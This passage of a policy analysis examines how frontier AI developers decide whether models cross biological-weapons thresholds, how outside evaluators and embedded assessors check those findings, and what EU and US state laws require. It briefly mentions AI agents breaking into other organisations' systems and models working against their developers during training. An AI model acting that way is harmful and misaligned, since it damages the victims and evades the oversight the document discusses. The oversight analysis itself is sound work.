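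The consequences of a crossing give some idea of Anthropic's motive for avoiding one. The extra restrictions on Fable 5 already covered some of what Anthropic planned for a CB-2 model, so avoiding a crossing saved it little effort on safeguards. A crossing would have been more awkward for security, because Anthropic's recommendation for the industry includes strong protection against theft of the weights. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic concedes that a determined, sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting at the model's unprotected biological abilities. Declaring a crossing would therefore have meant admitting that the company fell short of its own recommendation.

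Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

- **A verdict under both texts.** Anthropic could publish its judgement of Mythos 5 under version 3.1. If the model was below the old threshold as well, the rewording made no difference to it.
- **Dated drafts.** If staff proposed the new definition before they saw results from Mythos 5, the results cannot have prompted it. An outside reviewer could check this without publishing anything sensitive.
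- **Earlier assessments.** Internal reports from 2025 would show whether staff were already asking if a model could replace a specialist.
- **What happens next.** If a later model does replace specialists and Anthropic declares a crossing without rewriting the threshold first, the correction will look sincere.

The first would be the easiest to produce and the most useful. On the evidence published so far, the new text describes an important threat better than the old one did. It probably also helped Anthropic avoid a much harder argument about Mythos 5. Anthropic could have had both reasons for the change. It could have avoided most of the suspicion by keeping the old threshold for models already in testing, or by adding a separate threshold for models that speed up experts.

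### Verdicts since the summer

Later verdicts depend partly on the one for Mythos 5. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5, which has the same underlying weights as Mythos 5. Earlier comparisons used Mythos Preview as the upper limit, and Anthropic had cleared that model with some confidence. Comparison with Mythos 5 is weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold, because Mythos 5 was itself borderline and a slightly less capable model may still be very close to the threshold.

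Anthropic publishes summaries of its model assessments on its Transparency Hub. In September, it reported there that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It described Claude Sonnet 5.5 as less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests.

These verdicts also affect how well Fable 5's protections work. When a request triggers Fable 5's biology restrictions in Anthropic's own apps, the latest Opus model answers instead. In June that was Opus 4.8, which was clearly weaker. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, so switching to it would reduce the capability available to users much less, unless Opus 5 has comparable restrictions.

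In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High rather than Critical in biology. OpenAI's pandemic experts had reported much the same weakness in original thinking as Anthropic's reviewers found in Mythos 5. Both companies' upper thresholds therefore depend heavily on whether models can produce original ideas, which is hard to score. An important difference is that significant help to experts would count towards Critical but not towards CB-2.

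### What a precautionary verdict gains and hides

A company that treats a model as having crossed a threshold as a precaution can act without waiting for slow evidence, such as the result of a laboratory trial. This also removes much of the incentive for staff to understate the model's capabilities through weak elicitation or a generous baseline, because the safeguards will be applied whatever the tests show.

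Clearing a dangerous model could lead to a catastrophe, whereas applying safeguards to a harmless one delays some researchers because a classifier blocks their legitimate questions. Anthropic accepted such blocking with Fable 5, saying it had put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. Applying safeguards is therefore right even when a model is fairly unlikely to have crossed the threshold, provided the safeguards work and vetted scientists can get an exemption.

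The drawback is that the company has less reason to find out what its model can do. Anthropic writes that once safeguards are in place, whether a model has crossed the threshold is "less load-bearing", and that it may analyse the question in less detail. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but it gives some models with very different abilities the same classification. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as a possible crossing because a trial gave a borderline result. Thirteen months later it gave Mythos 5 the same classification for known weapons, although experts said the newer model could do a specialist consultant's work.

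The size of the risk without safeguards matters because safeguards can fail. Suppose one model would cause 1 expected death a year without safeguards and another would cause 50, and the same safeguards remove 99% of the risk from each. The remaining risk is 0.01 expected deaths a year for the first model and 0.5 for the second. Both companies could truthfully report that they had treated their model as having crossed the threshold and applied strong safeguards. Judging whether a 99% reduction was enough would require an estimate of the risk without safeguards, which a company can skip once it decides to treat the model as having crossed.

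The label can also change when others repeat it. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, lists the lower threshold as "likely crossed". For Opus 4.8, a similar model, Anthropic wrote only that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes, and that the model's results were consistent with significant uplift. A policymaker may take "likely crossed" to mean that somebody has measured the danger, or "precautionary" to mean that the danger is theoretical. A developer could prevent both misunderstandings by publishing its estimate of the chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

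Precaution is also easiest when it requires little extra work. Anthropic and OpenAI had prepared their safeguards against novices making known weapons before they applied them, so they would have gained little by treating their models as below the threshold. At the higher thresholds, the matching safeguards are expensive or do not yet exist, and OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified some. Companies therefore have the strongest incentive at these higher thresholds to conclude that a borderline model has not crossed them.

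## Who checks a developer's finding

Developers decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a biological threshold. Outsiders can check the decision by testing the model, reviewing the developer's reasoning, confirming that the developer followed its own procedure, or certifying that its safeguards work. By November 2026, outside specialists had done some testing and reviewing in biology. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not promised in their policies to have an outsider confirm their decision about a biological threshold before a release.

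### Four kinds of check

| Check | Question it answers | Access it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Would a second team get similar results? | Versions with and without safeguards, computing power, enough time | Whether the developer weighed all its evidence sensibly |
| Reviewing the reasoning | Does the verdict follow from the evidence? | The unredacted report, the underlying data, staff who will answer questions | Whether the data are right |
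| Checking procedure | Did the company do what its policy requires? | Dated records, approvals, interviews | Whether the policy or the verdict is any good |
| Certifying safeguards | Do the protections work as claimed? | The live system with protections on, monitoring records, details of security | How dangerous the model would be without them |

Testers need the right version of a model for each check. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused all of SecureBio's DNA screening requests was useful for checking safeguards but not for measuring capability.

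A reviewer may be able to check a developer's reasoning without using the model. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it had to determine whether an attacker could retrain them to reach its High threshold in biology. Testing this required resource-intensive retraining, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method. Such a review takes fewer resources than repeating the work, but the assessors depend on the developer's own results.

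An invented example shows how much that dependence can matter. Suppose a developer wrongly clears 10 out of every 100 dangerous models, five because its test data are faulty and five because it reasons badly from good data. A reviewer who catches four of the five reasoning errors but cannot tell that the test data are faulty leaves six errors, as does a tester who catches four of the five data errors but never sees the reasoning. Together they leave two.

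Checking whether a developer followed its procedure takes less knowledge of biology than checking its finding. An auditor with Anthropic's records could have spotted the late round of evaluations in the first year of the company's policy. The auditor would have found it harder to judge whether that year's gaps in elicitation had changed any finding, because that is a scientific question.

An assessor needs a standard to certify safeguards against. For the protection of model weights, RAND's security levels come closest, but Google points out in its framework that RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". For misuse, OpenAI says it will have third parties stress-test safeguards if it thinks a release warrants this and if good testers are available. Such a test can find weaknesses, but it cannot certify the safeguards without an agreed pass mark.

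### Who decides inside each company

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what it means for releasing or developing models. They see colleagues' criticisms of the draft before deciding, then send the report, their decision and the criticisms to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two people propose changes to Anthropic's policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Because they both decide whether a model has crossed CB-2 and propose how CB-2 is worded, an outside check is more valuable when the wording changes shortly before a close decision.

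Employees provide some check on these decisions. At least 200 of them receive the complete Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The board gets a quarterly update on these complaints, whether or not an investigation has confirmed them. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

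The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. It can also act without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee, set up in May 2024, oversees both. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Under the framework, the board can also reverse a decision.

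It is less clear how consistently the advisory group takes part. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. There has also been a dispute about the preparedness team, whose staff prepare the evidence. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

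Google gives the least detail. Its framework assigns the decision to accept a model's remaining risk to "the appropriate governance function", without naming it. The governance section is one paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate problems. In a 2026 post, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's staff objects that readers cannot tell who may block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google promises to assess its adherence to the framework at least once a year, but it does not promise to publish the result.

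Keeping the decision inside the company has practical advantages. Staff know the model best, can see hazardous results without new security arrangements, and can act within days. But at Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes or shares in the final decision and is also responsible for revenue and launch dates. Their boards can correct a bad decision only if they learn enough to recognise it, and most of their information comes from the executives they oversee.

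### Anthropic's rules on outside review

Anthropic has the most detailed rules of the three on outside review, and they require less than a quick reading suggests. The company says it will "work toward" regular public reviews of its Risk Reports. It must obtain a full one only when a report meets two conditions together:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
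- Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can make this finding.

Neither condition refers to biology, so a model could cross CB-2 and Anthropic could redact most of the biological analysis on safety grounds without making a review mandatory. If the same report also covered a model able to automate AI research, the review requirement would apply to the whole report, including the biological analysis.

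The Trust can close this gap by requesting a review of the biological section alone. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in April 2026, allows it to request a public or private review of a Risk Report or of particular sections. The same version gives the Trust the power to approve the choice of reviewers.

In a full review, Anthropic gives outside reviewers the report with only those parts removed that the law forbids it to share or that it must withhold to protect its legal rights. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, and they identify where they disagree and what would reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days, and they may criticise the company's conduct as long as they leave out confidential information.

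The weakness of these reviews is that they would usually come too late to stop a release. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and Risk Reports mostly cover models already on sale. A critical review could still persuade Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards or withdraw a model. The company hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at a report, and says it may require this later.

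Most findings about a new model's biological risk first appear in system cards, which these rules do not cover. The Trust might therefore have to wait months, until the next Risk Report, before it could request a review of a finding like the one on Mythos 5.

Anthropic will also commission a third party about once a year to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report on time without judging whether its conclusions were correct.

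Anthropic does not appear to have declared that any model has crossed the automated research threshold, so the reviews published so far seem to have been voluntary. METR has reviewed several Risk Reports, including the one where it thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. SecureBio has published a report on a recent Risk Report, extending this scrutiny to biology. METR's public disagreement with the company is a good sign, because reviews would mean little if outsiders always agreed.

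### Outside testers of biological capability

Most outside organisations involved in biological assessments do not check the developer's verdict. Dyno Therapeutics supplied harmless design tasks to Anthropic, and Sequitur Research ran a simulated laboratory test for OpenAI. Their involvement can improve a test, but the developer still decides which tests to use and what the scores mean.

SecureBio comes closer to being an independent tester because it runs its own benchmarks and publishes its own findings. It had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 18 days, which was long enough for automated tests and some expert questioning but far too short for a laboratory trial with volunteers.

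The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that evaluate advanced models. They do not depend on developers for funding, and governments can give their staff access to classified knowledge about weapons that private testers rarely have. But a government may want to keep the results secret, and the public would then know only that an evaluation took place.

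None of the three developers guarantees that outsiders will test a model for biological risks before release. OpenAI will work with independent evaluators if it decides a release needs deeper testing and if outside evaluation is "available and feasible". Anthropic will report outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google may involve outside experts "as needed", but does not say when, in what role or with what information. All three can therefore skip outside testing when time is short, which is when their own staff are most likely to miss something.

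Whether an outside evaluator can publish its findings depends on its contract with the developer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, describes a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. This is reasonable for a dangerous protocol or a trade secret. But one person with experience of such deals told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge the risk. The amount of computing power used in a test is a likely example, since it could reveal something about the business and also determine how far to trust a low score.

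### A worked case: the verdict on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. A small group of outside researchers assessed that finding using only what the company had published. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but criticised how Anthropic had reached its conclusion.

The researchers were able to examine the structure of the argument using public material. They found that it rested mainly on experts' reports that the model lacked strategic judgement and original ideas and did not give well-calibrated technical advice. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The researchers also noted that Anthropic did not seem to have introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May 2026.

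They could also check some of the test conditions. In the RNA design task, the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the units of text that companies charge for. Those tokens would cost about $50 at public prices for Fable 5.1. The researchers estimated that a suitable scientist would earn $150 to $250 an hour, or $300 to $750 for the two to three hours that human participants had, and that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources overall. Models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget, so the test may have understated what Mythos 5.1 could do.

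Giving a model and a scientist the same budget is a fair way to compare them, but CB-2 concerns teams with millions of dollars, and one million would pay for 20,000 runs at $50 each. More computing power might not raise the score much, but outsiders without access to the model cannot find out. Anthropic could test this cheaply, since ten times the tokens would cost about $500 at public prices. The researchers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with more computing power, or justify the limit.

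The evidence Anthropic's reviewers most needed was private. They could not read the red-teamers' conversations, see how much the experts disagreed, or run the model. Their agreement only weakly confirms the verdict, because they started from evidence Anthropic had selected. If the experts had missed one of the model's abilities, both the company and its reviewers would have missed it.

The researchers were most concerned about the lack of outside checking. Anthropic had given third parties a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as the risk of it acting autonomously, but had disclosed nothing similar for chemical and biological weapons. The researchers took this as a sign that no third party had been asked. The lack of disclosure is some evidence for that, though an assessment could have taken place in secret. They recommended that, at minimum, an outside assessor should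 see all the private data behind Anthropic's finding, put follow-up questions to staff and publish its conclusions, and they cited SecureBio's work on the Risk Report as an example to follow. They also wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts and help third parties develop new CB-2 tests.

Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly, but in October 2026 it announced that it was working with SecureBio as an evaluator. This could meet the main recommendation if the arrangement covers verdicts on individual models. The recommendation is modest, since a review of existing data could be done in weeks and need not delay work on the model. When a verdict depends on the opinions of a few experts, such a review would also be more useful than another round of automated tests.

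### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar promise. By late November both companies had started admitting evaluators, on different terms.

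The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also listed SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with others. SecureBio matters most for biology because its staff know the subject and have examined a Risk Report before.

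On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will study whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring and other safeguards work. None has the job of checking a biological threshold. The assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

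The assessors also have less access than an employee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements support much of the article's account. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be more limited than METR had proposed.

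Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to an NPR report carried by Head Topics (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary action, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge.

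Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", but two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wants only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. A right of approval is a serious limit because it lets a company block unwelcome conclusions as well as confidential information.

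Evaluators also need employees to feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three staff for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and frightened staff are less likely to tell an evaluator about a doubtful test.

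Embedded access matters less for measuring biological capability than for some other risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) mainly argues that tests on a finished model come too late, since a model that works against its developer could do harm during training or internal use. Biological thresholds mostly concern what outside users could do with a released model, so a good test of the final version without its safeguards covers much of the danger.

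Embedded evaluators would be more useful for checking how a company reached its verdict. Unlike testers with access only to the model, they could see which tests staff dropped, what the first draft of an assessment concluded, whether a red-teamer's objection disappeared before the final version, and when staff drafted the new definition of CB-2.

### Independence, expertise, clearance and pay

Anthropic's policy sets strict independence rules for reviewers of Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the work and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Close personal relationships with Anthropic staff also disqualify them. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success.

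Accenture, as an embedded evaluator, does not have to meet these rules, and it might struggle to. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, which gives it some independence, but a harsh report could damage a product line it helps to sell. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

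Non-profits such as METR and SecureBio avoid that conflict but have another, because they need developers to give them access, and a company can invite a more lenient evaluator next time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess. If non-profits used their own funding, as Anthropic has discussed for some pilots, developers would not pay them, but they would still need an invitation. Letting someone other than the developer choose the reviewer would help more. The Trust's power to approve reviewers is a step in this direction, though Anthropic still proposes the names.

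In biology, expertise can also conflict with independence, because some of the few people with the right knowledge already work with developers. SecureBio helped create the Virology Capabilities Test and the long virology tasks that Anthropic uses. If it reviewed a developer's finding that relied on those tests, it would partly be judging its own work. Excluding SecureBio would leave the review to people who know less, so it would be better to pair it with biologists who did not help design the tests.

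The need for security clearance further limits who can check a finding. Anthropic's policy lets it withhold material from a reviewer when the law requires it, including under national security restrictions. A private evaluator without clearance might therefore not see the part of a biological assessment that deals with the most realistic threats. A government institute could examine that part and leave the rest to an evaluator who is free to publish.

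Time can limit a review as much as access does. The three researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had a total of six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo Research, by contrast, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. A review of biological misuse would involve fewer records, but specialists would need to read long technical conversations, which AI agents might also misjudge.

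OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This right would be especially useful in biology, where reviewers will often have to keep their reasons secret. A reviewer could say that it had read the experts' scores but not their conversations, or that the company had refused a request for data, without revealing anything an attacker could use.

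## What laws require of thresholds and audits

Anthropic and OpenAI arranged their current outside reviews voluntarily, and either company could end them. Laws in some places give outsiders a more secure role. By December 2026 the European Union and California required the largest developers to have a safety framework, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect. None of these laws sets the capability level at which a model counts as biologically dangerous, so developers choose it themselves.

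| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Must the developer set a biological threshold? | Does the law fix its level? | Must an outsider check? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Yes, for companies that sign the Code | No | Usually, under the Code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
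| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | In effect, yes | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | In effect, yes | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027; main duties start in 2028 | In effect, yes, from 2028 | No | Yes, a yearly audit of compliance | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
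| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No | No | No, assessment is voluntary | No penalty for staying out |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | None reported | None reported | By promise only | No legal penalty |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk (AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025).

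The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incidents covered include those in which a model gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon. A framework without a biological threshold would therefore be hard to defend, even though the law does not explicitly require one.

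The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The law's baseline is therefore close to Google's, which is a world without generative AI. A developer can't qualify for the exclusion by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answers. But SB 53 does not forbid the competitor clauses in companies' own policies, because each developer writes its own rules for safeguards.

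When a company releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. An earlier draft of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

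The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A company's promises are therefore enforceable as long as it keeps them in the framework. The maximum penalty of $1 million is small even for a company that only just meets the revenue test, at 0.2% of its annual revenue.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a model crossing a biological threshold does not count as one. Biological misuse generally becomes reportable only after it has caused harm. The state is more likely to learn from employees that a company's judgment about a threshold is doubtful. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the Attorney General.

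### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles thresholds, whereas California asks how it "approaches" them. The stronger wording might help the state challenge a framework that says only that the company will set a threshold when it needs one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and the developers will pay the office's costs.

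Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an article by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amended Act specifies documents and deadlines but still gives no capability level.

Illinois copied most of its law from the other two states, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its main addition is an audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

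The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also gets a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the hazardous part of a biological assessment.

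The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. This is mainly a check of procedure, but the audited duties include the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has a reason to examine the evidence behind a claim that a model is below a threshold. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. An auditor could therefore find that staff had reasonable grounds for their conclusion without deciding whether it was right.

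Illinois requires auditors to have experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models, but doesn't require any expertise in biology. The independence rule is also unclear in some cases. For instance, the Act doesn't specify whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic counts as a financial interest.

A version of the bill from before final passage, also published by the Illinois General Assembly, lists a missing audit as a violation that can lead to a fine. Developers may be able to follow a federal law instead, but only if Congress passes one that requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois.

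### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act itself does not require a biological threshold.

The details are in the safety chapter of a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act. Every signatory must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. Signatories must also define their own measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

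Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched properly and found nobody suitable. They send their framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Among these regimes, only the Commission has an explicit power to examine whether a biological finding is correct.

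OpenAI's public *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its framework under SB 53 and the summary that the Code requires. In it, OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside experts, which is weaker than the Code's default, though the full version that goes to the AI Office could be firmer. The company promises to review the document at least once a year and to publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days.

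### Voluntary schemes

California's SB 813 creates a role for independent verification organisations. The governor approved it on 9 September 2026, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026). The office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state will require these organisations to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards. AB 1405, signed the same day, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported.

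An early draft of SB 813 gave companies a stronger reason to take part. It would have granted civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). McNerney's office does not mention immunity when describing the new law. Immunity would have been risky for biological misuse, because victims would have lost the chance to sue if a certifier missed a dangerous capability. Without it, a developer with a borderline finding has little to gain from asking for verification.

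The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but not a fine. President Trump signed it with executives from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to press reports, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

### Why 50 deaths is not a capability level

The figure of 50 deaths or injuries describes the size of an incident, not a threshold. In the expected-harm formula, it sets a minimum for H, the harm from each success. The American laws give no figure for the number of attempts or the likelihood of success. The only test is whether the risk is foreseeable and "material".

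Suppose analysts expect ten attempted attacks a year. If a risk is material once a model adds a 1% annual chance of a successful attack, the model could raise each attempt's chance of success by about 1 in 1,000 before the law's definition applied. If an added annual chance of 1 in 10,000 is enough, the limit falls to about 1 in 100,000. The law's text allows both readings. Even with an agreed limit, someone would have to work out which test score corresponds to it.

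OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The later framework it wrote for regulators uses 50 deaths or $1 billion. Yet OpenAI describes the second of the three risk tiers in the later framework in almost the same words as the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. The company could reasonably reply that a novice who can make a known weapon could cause either amount of harm. In that case, the statutory figure does not affect where the company sets the threshold.

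The phrase "expert-level assistance" comes closer to describing a capability, but it has no pass mark either. In the Amazon study, the result for expert-level instruction depended on where the researchers set the cut-off. The phrase also covers help with either creating or releasing a weapon, whereas Anthropic's CB-1 requires both. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it and still fall below Anthropic's threshold.

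The law counts each incident separately, so its figures are also hard to compare with estimates of yearly harm, as Anterola and colleagues point out in their work on cyberattacks. Ten attacks that each killed 20 people would cause 200 deaths, but none would meet the definition unless it also injured enough people or did enough damage.

### A developer that rewrites its threshold

Suppose a developer's published threshold covers any model that significantly helps people with basic training to make a known biological weapon. Tests suggest that the developer's new model crosses it. On 25 March, staff replace "significantly helps" with "enables most such people to succeed". They find that the model falls below the new threshold, and the developer releases it on 1 April without the stronger safeguards.

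The legal position depends on whether the company keeps the new wording private, publishes it without an explanation, or publishes it with a weak one.

| Regime | New wording kept secret | Posted without a reason | Posted with a weak reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California; New York from 2027 | A breach, but someone has to discover it | A breach if the change is material | Probably no breach |
| Illinois from 2028 | A breach that the auditor should find | A breach that the auditor should report | Probably no breach, though the auditor may criticise the controls |
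| EU, for a signatory | A breach | A breach, since the AI Office must receive an explanation | The Commission can question the reason and test the model |
| SB 813 | Missed unless the company has invited a verifier | The same | The same |
| White House accord | An auditor may notice, without legal consequences | The same | The same |

In the American states, the company could avoid most of the trouble by explaining the change. California's rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, but doesn't require the justification to be good. In this example the deadline would fall on 24 April, more than three weeks after the release. The law also doesn't specify whether the old or the new wording applies to a model released in between.

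The company could argue that the change was not material. SB 53 does not define "material", and a company can present a new definition as a clarification of what it always meant, as Anthropic did in one of its accounts of the new CB-2. Replacing "significantly helps" with "enables most such people to succeed" would surely be material, because it could change whether a model meets the threshold. A new footnote about who counts as a novice could have the same effect, but a court would find it harder to judge whether that change was material.

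If the company kept the new wording secret, the Attorney General could probably bring a second case over its release report. A claim in the report that the model was "below our threshold" would mislead readers, who would assume it referred to the published wording. To prove this, the state would need internal drafts or a witness, and it might never learn of the change unless an employee came forward.

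An Illinois auditor would be better placed to find the drafts. But the audit happens once a year, so the report could arrive many months after the release, and the auditor would have no power to order stronger safeguards. In Europe, a signatory has to send the AI Office an updated framework within days, with a record of what changed and why. This works only if the office has staff who know enough biology to see what a change of wording does.

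### The case for leaving levels to developers

A level fixed in law could go out of date quickly. Suppose legislators had chosen the experts' average score on the Virology Capabilities Test. The leading models now far exceed that score, so the law would restrict all of them, but the score doesn't show whether any of them helps a novice in a laboratory. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024, he argued partly that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", according to a later California State Assembly analysis of SB 53.

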